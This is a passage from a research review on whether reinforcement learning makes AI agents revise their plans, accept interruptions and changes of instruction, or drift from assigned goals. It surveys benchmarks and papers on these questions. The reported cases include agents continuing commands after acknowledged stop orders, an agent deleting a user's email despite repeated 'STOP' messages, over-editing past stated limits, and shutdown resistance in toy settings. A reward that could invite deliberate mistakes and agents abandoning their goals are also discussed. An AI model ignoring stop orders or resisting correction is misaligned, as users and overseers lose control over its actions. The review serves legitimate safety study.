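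The rise in DeepSeek's word counts may partly reflect longer answers, which contain more words of every kind. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to the point where "wait" surged. On 500 questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek's figures are total counts, the model may have used these words no more often than before, relative to the length of its answers. Some of the extra length may have come from GRPO's division by length, since wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer when the researchers removed this and a second adjustment.

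The same researchers ran DeepSeek's base model on the 500 questions and found that it already re-checked its work before any reinforcement learning. In one answer it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They counted a case only if both a keyword search and a second language model detected it, because each method alone produced false positives. Nearly all the base models they tested showed some of this behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, showed more of it than the base model, so training seems to have strengthened an existing behaviour.

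### What a model has to do already

Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks in attempts that succeed. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tests how much this matters using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers gave two small models of similar size the same training. Both began with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30. Before training, Qwen backtracked and checked its results far more often than Llama.

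The researchers then showed Llama worked examples before its reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen. Its score stayed at 30 to 35 per cent when the reasoning in the examples was left empty or replaced with meaningless filler of the same length, so extra length alone did not help. Examples with backtracking but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama apparently needed the habit of trying something else before reinforcement learning could teach it to use that habit well.

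When the examples included backtracking, checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, Llama did more of the first two as training went on and less of the last two. This is direct evidence that rewarding only the result can make a model more willing to abandon an approach. But the evidence comes from small models playing a game that is mostly trial and error, where a player who never gives up on a combination will usually lose.

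### Learning how and learning when

Two studies examined models' internal activity to see what training changes. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They fed the same reasoning texts to the base model and recorded its internal activity shortly before each point where the text backtracked. They then subtracted the model's average activity from these recordings to get a direction, a pattern of numbers they could add to either model's activity while it was writing.

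Adding this pattern to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model, where the pattern came from, produced no backtracking. The base model therefore represented something relevant to backtracking, but it led to backtracking only in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues studied only one model. They also found the pattern in many places where no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

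Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids of base and reasoning models in which the base model wrote the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, a classifier identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, such as checking a result or backtracking. The researchers then used one of 5 to 15 stored patterns to nudge the base model towards that kind of step.

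For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models, while nudging only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. When the kind of step was chosen at random, which was tested in two pairs, the hybrids closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap. For models trained by imitation, they closed only about a tenth of it. They closed almost none of it for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which fits the finding that the base model does not act on its own backtracking signal.

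Venhoff and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn from reinforcement learning when to use abilities they already have, whereas they gain new abilities from imitation. Their hybrid models needed the reasoning model running alongside to determine when to intervene, and their results combine all kinds of reasoning steps. Still, if the conclusion holds for backtracking, models trained with outcome-based reward learn a rule for when to change approach, which a time-consistent policy needs.

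### Whether second thoughts change the answer

A model can write "wait" and then keep the same answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 answers from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every point where the working reached a possible final answer, then compared each of these answers with the one before it. More than 90 per cent of the later answers repeated the previous one. In most models, fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer.

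Kang and colleagues found that the reasoning models produced after their first candidate answer took up between 17 and 48 per cent of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones. But the study counted only reconsideration that came after a model had reached an answer. If a model tried factoring an equation, gave up halfway and used a formula, that change of plan counted as part of the first try. The result therefore applies to double-checking finished answers, and much useful backtracking could happen before that.

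d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the working. They trained three small models with GRPO and collected more than a million answers to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles at many stages of training. A language model judged that the strategy had changed in about 6.3 per cent of the answers. Such changes did not become more common with training, and answers that contained them were usually less accurate.

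Lower accuracy does not show that changing strategy did harm, because even on the same problem, a model is more likely to change strategy in an attempt that is already going badly and might have failed anyway. The training also had little effect. The smallest model improved from 31 to 35 per cent on mathematics and solved almost no sliding-block puzzles before or after training, so it had few successes from which to learn when to switch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved far more, which may explain why its use of reflective words rose sharply while these models' changes of strategy did not.

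*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers with and without re-checking on the same questions. For each question on which the model had re-checked its work at least once, the researchers took 100 new answers. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with re-checking were no more accurate than those without.

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that training might leave a model with second thoughts that do nothing, because it reinforces useless steps in successful attempts along with useful ones. In one experiment, a model learned a hidden rule for approving loans, such as favouring applicants from one country, and followed it 99.5 per cent of the time. When it had to answer without writing any reasoning first, it still followed the rule 74 or 81 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.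 But guessing would probably get about half the cases right, so the written reasoning may have contributed a good deal to the model's accuracy.

Counting words can also miss real changes of approach. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. What a model tries next is therefore better evidence that it can backtrack than how often it writes "wait".

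### How training can remove self-correction

Outcome-based reward can also teach a model to keep its first answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same message whether the first answer was right or wrong.

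| Training | Right at first attempt | Right at second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitate its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus cases where a right answer stays right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitate wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
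| The same, plus cases where a right answer stays right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Without training, the model gave up right answers much more often than it fixed wrong ones. Training by imitation mostly made it cautious about changing its answers. In one version, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The training examples also contained the old model's mistakes, so as training went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

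Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated mistakes because the model practises on its own current answers. Kumar and colleagues first tried simply rewarding the model for a correct second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to rarely change its answer. Their explanation is that a model can score equally well on the training problems by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to get the answer right the first time and repeat it. The second strategy is easier to learn, but on new problems the first answer will sometimes be wrong, and only a model that can correct itself will recover.

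Their method, SCoRe, makes the easier strategy less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the untrained model, so the model cannot succeed simply by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the model gets a bonus of 2 for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty of 2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Leaving out the first stage cut the improvement between attempts from 4.4 to 2.2 percentage points, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6.

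The bonus could in principle reward a model for making mistakes on purpose. With α at 2, two right answers score a total of 2, but a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3. This resembles the agent that provokes a change of instruction because the change brings a high reward. There was no sign of this on the mathematics problems, where the model got 60.0 per cent right at the first attempt whether or not it had trained with the bonus.

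Most of SCoRe's gain came from teaching the model when to leave an answer alone. Before training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first. After training, it scored 4.4 points higher, a change of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On programming problems, by contrast, most of the gain came from fixing wrong answers. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, while the share on which it spoiled a right one fell from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent.

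### Switching too often and too rarely

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability q. If it reconsiders, it spoils a right answer with probability a and fixes a wrong one with probability b. Reconsidering raises its accuracy when

(1 − q) × b > q × a

which is the same as q < b/(a + b). The untrained Gemini model spoiled about 30 per cent of its right answers and fixed about 10 per cent of its wrong ones. If those rates were the same on every problem, it should have reconsidered only when its first answer had less than a 24 per cent chance of being right. After SCoRe, the rates were about 2 and 14.5 per cent, and the threshold rose to 86 per cent. As a model gets better at reconsidering, it becomes worthwhile to do so more often.

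The same reasoning suggests that a model should reconsider mainly when it is unsure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this by giving a model its own answer and telling it to reconsider step by step. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Prompting it to reconsider when uncertainty was high improved accuracy on all three kinds of problem, with a gain of 8.4 percentage points in mathematics. The models' own changes of strategy were not reliably helpful even when uncertainty was high, so the models had not learned when to reconsider.

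In all these experiments, a model that backtracks only has to generate more tokens. The discarded reasoning stays in its context and may mislead it, but nothing outside the text has changed. The billing agent, by contrast, has rewritten forty files and may have altered live records. In the migration example, an agent whose trial run corrupts dates succeeds 20 per cent of the time if it keeps the fast tool and 50 per cent if it switches. Suppose that switching also requires restoring the old records, and that a failed restoration ruins the attempt. If restoration fails with probability u, switching succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − u), which is above 20 per cent only if u is below 60 per cent.

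An agent that learned to switch plans on problems where it could undo its steps without losing anything could therefore switch too readily on live data. An agent that keeps going after irreversible steps may be making the best choice still open to it. To find out whether an agent is committed to its plan, an experimenter would have to vary how hard the work is to undo while keeping the plan's chance of success the same. When work is hard to undo, an agent also has a reason to act differently from the start, for example by making a backup. The backup helps it recover from its own mistakes and makes a later change of instruction easier to carry out, even if the developers never score such changes.

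### A new method or a new goal

Backtracking models show that outcome-based reward does not always produce rigid sequences of actions. In Countdown, this kind of reward made models more willing to abandon a failing combination. The theory of time consistency predicts this, because the models kept the same goal and changed only their method, as in the earlier example, where switching after a failed check raised the success rate from 60 to 80 per cent.

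The collapse that Kumar and colleagues found is consistent with this. Their model kept its first answers because keeping them scored about as well on the training problems as correcting them. The same kind of reward can therefore produce a model that revises its work or one that does not, depending on the task, the model's initial habits and how easily it can succeed on the first try.

None of this evidence shows how a model responds when someone changes the goal. A user might ask for the largest solution of an equation and then, halfway through, ask for the smallest. A model could try five methods, check each one and still report the largest solution. It would have backtracked well but ignored the user's change, and it would earn full reward if the scoring program still expected the largest solution. Separate experiments test how reasoning models respond to updates from outside.

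Skill at backtracking removes one obstacle to accepting a new instruction, since a model that can't drop a half-finished approach will struggle to follow "do it another way" even if it tries. But the same skill would help an agent get around a user's intervention, as Soares argued.

### Could the habit spread to goals?

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that the ability to abandon strategies might eventually lead an AI to abandon its goals. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its next action at the bottom. For the billing agent, the stack might run from "help the user" through "move the records" and "use the fast tool" to "fix this date format". Long tasks require an agent to notice when something in the stack no longer makes sense and return to the level above, which they call stepping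 back.

Lucassen and colleagues propose that the agent should step back whenever planning again from some level, with everything it now knows, would change its next action. Stepping back sooner wastes time on arriving at the same plan again, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will drop. They expect more capable agents to follow this rule more closely because it helps with every kind of task.

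The rule applies at every level, including the top. Suppose an agent behaves well only because it has never examined one of its broad aims, which it would reject if it did. If the agent followed the rule fully, it would eventually examine the aim and drop it, perhaps after behaving well for a long time. Training would not reveal this beforehand if the agent never reconsidered the aim during training.

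The paper reports three tests on OpenAI models that were already old by 2026:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations, starting by factoring and switching to the standard formula if necessary. The researchers paused the working every 50 characters and asked whether the model should change approach. GPT-4 said yes more often just before it actually switched, as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.
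- Four models repeatedly chose between three options with random payouts averaging 50, 100 and 150. None reliably settled on the best option. GPT-3.5 did worst, but there was no consistent order among the versions of GPT-4.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4's choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, while GPT-3.5 did not.

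Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary. In the first test, the answers changed noticeably with the wording of the question, and the researchers had to pick one wording arbitrarily. They meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but both examples in the paper can be, so some changes of approach may have been unnecessary.

The card test is also weak evidence about goals. A Dominion player wants cards in order to win, so a model that removes a cycle from its card preferences is improving its strategy without reconsidering whether to win. The researchers say GPT-4's greater consistency might mean it is approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct it, or preferences that do not.

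The argument also has a gap. An agent usually drops a strategy because it is a poor way to achieve a higher-level goal. If the billing agent's highest goal is to do what its user currently wants, failures at lower levels give it no reason to reject that goal, and stepping back as far as possible only returns it to the user's latest instruction. The danger is greater if the agent helps the user as a means to something else, such as a high score, because stepping back could then lead it to a better way to get the score than helping the user. Very difficult work adds to the risk because repeated failure pushes an agent to question higher and higher levels of its plan.

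Even if the habit spread to goals, it would not make an agent corrigible, because accepting a redirection means letting the user decide which goal replaces the old one. An agent that decides to abandon the migration without being asked has changed its own goal, and it may hold to the new one just as firmly when the user objects.

Developers could try rewarding an agent for quickly noticing recent, low-level mistakes while giving it no practice at questioning its broad aims. If the agent got stuck because of a higher-level problem, a person could restart it with a new plan. But such an agent would be slow to notice a bad decision made early in a task, and on long tasks early decisions affect more of the work than later ones do.

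## How current agents respond to interruption and new instructions

If the billing agent keeps working on the original migration after its user writes "do it another way", there are at least four possible explanations. The surrounding software may have lost the message or failed to enforce it. The model may have misunderstood the message, for example by doubting that it came from the user. It may have understood the message but been unable to fit the change into its existing work. Or it may have preferred the original goal. Training on long episodes might produce this last kind of resistance, but any of the four can cause a low benchmark score.

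### Changing a web task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* introduced InterruptBench in April 2026, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. The researchers had a language model rewrite each task so that the first instruction was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message added, revised or retracted a detail. They ran each agent to the end on the first instruction, replayed the first 60 per cent of its actions, inserted the later message and let the agent continue.

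After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50 per cent of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55 per cent within 30. Within 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 38, DeepSeek-V3.1 30, a Qwen3 model 26 and Mistral Large 3 only 23. The researchers also ran each agent without the message but judged it by the user's final wishes. The published counts for Claude Opus 4.5 give these success rates:

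| Type of change | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

An agent that never received a revision almost always failed, so nearly all successes after a revision came from acting on it. Receiving a retraction matters less, presumably because an answer that meets the withdrawn restriction often meets the looser request too.

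Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 45 per cent of the tasks even with the message, but some of these failures probably had nothing to do with the interruption. InterruptBench has no runs in which the agent gets the full, correct task at the start, so it cannot show how many tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Its messages are also milder than "do it another way", because they supply information without making the agent's earlier progress worthless.

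Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better with later messages, with a success rate of 47 per cent when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 per cent when it came four-fifths of the way through. The researchers conclude that weaker models get worse as the message comes later, but their figures contain an apparent copying error. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical results on every website at three of the four interruption points. These figures also put Haiku at 28 per cent at the 60 per cent point, ten points below its main result.

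Some newer benchmarks compare agents that receive new information partway through a task with agents that have it all from the start. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (October 2026) gives agents the same starting code and final tests whether the user states everything at once, adds requirements gradually or also reports bugs along the way. *AGIBenchmark* (November 2026) tests how agents respond to an explicit correction and has a condition in which they get the final information at the start. *SWE-Shift* (2026) sorts mid-task changes into 12 kinds, such as a revised goal or a colleague's edit to the same code. These categories can help researchers tell whether an agent has trouble with new goals in particular or with any change to its surroundings.

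### Stops that the software does not enforce

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a personal computer. The agent had worked properly on a test inbox for weeks before she tried it on her real one. Goldman (2026) reported the incident for Fortune in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

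Yue explained that she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's history to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. (In theory, such forgetting can also break time consistency.) A screenshot shows that she sent three orders between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, beginning with "Do not do that" and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

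Compaction explains why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why it ignored the later messages. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for a test version whose number gives the date 24 February, the day after Yue's post, suggest an explanation. The new version treated "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" as commands to abort. Before that, the program probably handled at least two of Yue's three orders as ordinary text.

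Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can hold an ordinary text message until the current run ends, pass it to the model during the run, or abort the run. If Yue's agent was holding messages, the model would not have received hers until the run ended. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the program now passes messages into the active run by default, but this does not interrupt a tool that is already running. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a coding agent that reads queued messages only after finishing its current turn, unless the user selects "Steer now". A separate "Stop" control interrupts the work.

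It is unclear from Yue's account whether the model read any of her orders in time, so the incident is weak evidence about what the model preferred. It is good evidence that an agent's software can prevent a stop request from taking effect.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (July 2026) tested six frameworks, the programs that developers use to connect a model to its tools. Many let a developer require human approval before a risky action. Suppose the billing agent asks for approval to delete the old database and, in the same step, emails customers that the move is complete. The framework pauses the deletion, but the email goes out while the user is still deciding. Khan used scripted plans instead of a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework.

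| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | An action takes effect after cancellation | An action takes effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Offers no approval before an action | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |
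| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some cancellation failures depend on how the developer wrote the tool. In several frameworks, cancelling worked for one kind of tool but not for tools that run on a separate thread.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 actions in later steps or the 363 that depended on the approval did. Real models can trigger this fault. In tasks Khan wrote to test this, GPT-4o planned an action that needed approval alongside another action in 14 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 per cent. When he connected live models to unmodified frameworks, actions ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model produced such a plan. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one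 at a time, so the fault rarely had any effect.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the violations he had measured, as long as no action could bypass it.

### Models that doubt the update

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested how open-weight models handle interruptions while reasoning about mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, which first appeared in October 2025. They recorded a model's full reasoning on each problem, cut it off between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through, and inserted a stop, a request to hurry or a changed fact.

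The stop ended the model's reasoning and made it answer. Accuracy was generally higher when the stop came later. After early stops on hard problems, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer ten times as long. On programming problems, some of this reasoning appeared in code comments. Habit is a simpler explanation for this than evasion, at least for the smallest model tested, which often gave its answer first and then wrote out reasoning that could no longer affect it.

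When asked to hurry on difficult problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and answered, which lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent. These models complied too readily, and an agent that abandoned a database migration as abruptly could leave the records unusable.

Accuracy fell most when an update changed a fact in the problem. In one programming problem, for example, the update changed the lowest possible judge's score from 0 to 1. Late updates lowered accuracy by up to 60 per cent. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors. For updates 30 per cent of the way through, they attributed about 80 per cent of the errors to "self-doubt", in which the model questioned whether the update was correct and went on solving the original problem. GPT-OSS-20B rarely did this.

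The models had some reason to doubt the update, because Wu and colleagues inserted it into the models' own reasoning, where it contradicted the problem as first stated. The opening instructions had told the models to expect updates in a certain format, but this was often not enough. The researchers then added a short passage in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This was enough on two easier sets of mathematics questions and helped on harder ones, but Qwen3-8B in particular remained unreliable on programming problems. A reworded passage worked about equally well.

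Confirming the source of an update should help a model that doubts where the update came from, but it gives the model no new reason to prefer a different answer. The results on easy problems therefore suggest that models misunderstood the update rather than preferred the old goal. Doubt about the source cannot explain all the failures on harder problems, where models may also have had trouble revising a long chain of reasoning.

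### Old requirements that keep their influence

An agent may correctly interpret a new request and still produce a result influenced by the old one. In one InterruptBench example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user adds that the trip should start at Randyland, a Pittsburgh landmark. In the failed attempt, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful attempt, it updates the form and calculates the route again.

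Zhang and colleagues measured this problem in September 2026 with newer models and many changes per conversation. They compared how often a model fully solved a task given in one message with how often it solved the same task when it had to work out the final request from a changing conversation. These are the results for the hardest conversations:

| Model | Final task in one message | Final task after many changes |
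|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 19% |

The same final task was much harder after many changes. Length alone does not explain this, because equally long conversations without changes did little harm. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the difficulty was working out which requirements still applied. With only the conversation, the average score on a medium-difficulty version was 0.37. It rose to 0.47 when a separate model kept a list of current requirements, and to 0.55 when the researchers supplied a perfect list. When the task was given in a single message, the score was 0.78.

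Even a perfect list therefore recovered less than half of the loss while the old conversation remained in context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requirement may already have led to conclusions or plans that remain after it is withdrawn. For the billing agent, these might include a table layout that made sense only with the old migration tool.

An interruption can also make an agent miss requirements that have not changed. *Switch-SWE* (November 2026) makes coding agents switch between unfinished tasks. In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to make two related changes to Click, a library for building command-line programs. Without an interruption, its code passed all seven tests of the new behaviour. When the model switched away and back, its code passed three, because it built the later change on an incomplete version of the earlier one. The user had not replaced any goal, so a preference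 for an old goal cannot explain the failure.

Agents may have the most difficulty integrating changes that contradict something they have already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) tests this in tasks such as arranging travel, where each new instruction conflicts with an earlier action. It also varies how many of the agent's tools have reversible effects. Without that control, an agent may appear to be refusing to cancel a booking when it has no way to do so.

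### Evidence of a preference for the old goal

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) comes closest of these studies to testing disobedience directly. Agents checked a server's health by running several harmless commands. After the first or second command, they received a notice to stop, issue no more commands and report what they had done. The notice appeared either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

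GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never acknowledged the notice when it came in a command's output, so they may have overlooked it. When the notice came in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check.

In those 20 runs, the software had clearly delivered the message, and stopping required no difficult rework. The remaining explanations are a preference for finishing the task or a misunderstanding about whether the notice overrode the user's request. Long training episodes probably caused neither, because both models date from 2024, before agents could work for hours. The result did not hold for every model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs in the same set-up.

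Munirathinam also tested a program that ended the run when it detected the notice, whether or not the model would have stopped on its own. It worked in all 120 trials across six models, whereas only 23 per cent of agents stopped without it.

Other evidence of ignored corrections is harder to interpret. *Wink* (February 2026) examined attempts to get misbehaving coding agents back on track. In 37 per cent of the attempts that failed, the agent disregarded the correction. This figure does not show how often agents disregard corrections overall, or whether they misunderstood the instructions or preferred what they were doing.

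Agents can also give in too easily. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (October 2026), users repeatedly asked coding agents to improve code that no longer needed it. On a set of Java homework programs, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to edit the code in 72 per cent of the turns in which it had said it should stop, more than twice the rate of any other model tested. On another set, its edits after first saying it should stop added up to more than six times the size of the original code. This behaviour does not fit a general reluctance to change course, because an agent that always held to its own plan would have refused.

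Users often interrupt agents without changing the goal. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from April, a user asked an agent to update a README file, which explains how to use a piece of software. The agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word. If the agent had ignored the interruption, it would have been departing from its original instruction.

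Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that frontier models have resisted shutdown in toy settings.

### Isolating the effect of long-episode training

None of these studies compares the same model before and after training on long episodes. Such a comparison would use two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, one from before that training and one from after. Both would need the same history, half-finished files and message. Otherwise, the later checkpoint might respond differently only because it had made more progress or had different work to undo.

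The experimenter would also have to rule out the other explanations. Recording the exact text sent to the model would show whether the message arrived. Asking a separate copy of each checkpoint to state the current task would test whether it understood the message. To test whether each checkpoint is able to do the new task, the experimenter could start it from the same files with only the new instruction, so that it has no old goal to prefer.

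Suppose this experiment produced the following success rates on the new task:

| Instructions given | Before long-episode training | After long-episode training |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction only | 60% | 85% |
| Old instruction, then new instruction | 55% | 55% |

The harm from having an old instruction rose with training, from 5 to 30 percentage points. The second row alone doesn't show this increase because the agent also became more skilled.

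The larger gap could still come from difficulty incorporating the change, so the experimenter should also score each result against the old instruction. An agent that correctly finishes the original migration after the user has cancelled it behaves as if it prefers the old goal. If the resulting database satisfies neither instruction, the agent more likely confused the two.

A second message that requires the same rework but keeps the original goal could make the test more informative. For example, one message could tell the agent that the fast tool is corrupting dates and that it must switch to the slow one. The other could tell it that the user now wants a result that only the slow tool can produce. If long-episode training made the agent less willing to switch for the user's new request but not for the corrupted dates, an inability to switch would be a poor explanation for its resistance.

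The experiment would need two more checkpoints to identify which part of the training was responsible. One should have the same amount of training on short episodes, because any further training might weaken a model's tendency to follow instructions. The other should train on long episodes in which the instructions change, with each attempt scored on the new instruction. If only the checkpoint trained on long episodes and scored on the original instruction kept pursuing the old goal, the cause would be the combination of long episodes and that scoring rule, not episode length alone.

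## Whether agents hold to their goals over long tasks

If training on long episodes makes agents consistent, they should keep their goals unless someone with authority over the task changes them. When an agent fails to do this, researchers call it goal drift. Suppose the billing agent's user told it at the start to leave disputed invoices alone. If it is editing them by the third hour without a new instruction, it has drifted.

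### A simulated stock trader

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. They used the system prompt, a standing instruction given before any other message, to tell the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so the agent's trades showed which one it was pursuing.

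Each quarter, the agent might read about competitors doing better or get emails from unhappy stakeholders. If it started buying the wrong stocks, it saw articles praising the change. None of these messages included an instruction to adopt a different goal.

The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2. A separate score measured how much of its portfolio remained in stocks it should have sold.

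The experiment covered four models from 2024. When the system prompt only stated the goal, the scores after 30 quarters were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Some of it may therefore have come from a vague prompt, since a fund manager who hears repeated complaints from stakeholders might reasonably take them into account.

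In a harder test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, or up to about 91,000 tokens. Agents generally drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after the longest profit phase, with pressure added, the share of its portfolio in stocks it should have sold was 72 percentage points higher than usual.

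Arike and colleagues concluded that the agents drifted mainly because they were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, although some of the evidence for this was not statistically significant. When the team replaced the profit phase with one token repeated thousands of times, most models drifted much less, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they erased the agent's history but left its portfolio unchanged, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase.

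An agent can keep buying profitable stocks because its history is full of such purchases, even if it has no preference for profit. The same habit of repeating past actions could make the billing agent slow to follow "do it another way" after three hours on the old plan.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models did much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

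This inherited drift depended heavily on the task. Most of the agents recovered when they instead had to order a queue of emergency-room patients. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in the conversations it studied instead of continuing to grow, and that reminding the model of its goal reduced the drift.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct, but one of their experiments suggests that this need not happen. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT models switched reliably, including GPT-5.1, which had been the best at resisting drift. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. The researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, so these two models may not have noticed it.

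### Coding agents with values of their own

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that applied to every task. In one version, the agent had to send user records to a data system without anonymising them, under an agreement that authorised this. Comments in the code included warnings that auditors had objected. In the reverse version, the instruction required anonymised records, and the comments included arguments that anonymising made the data less useful.

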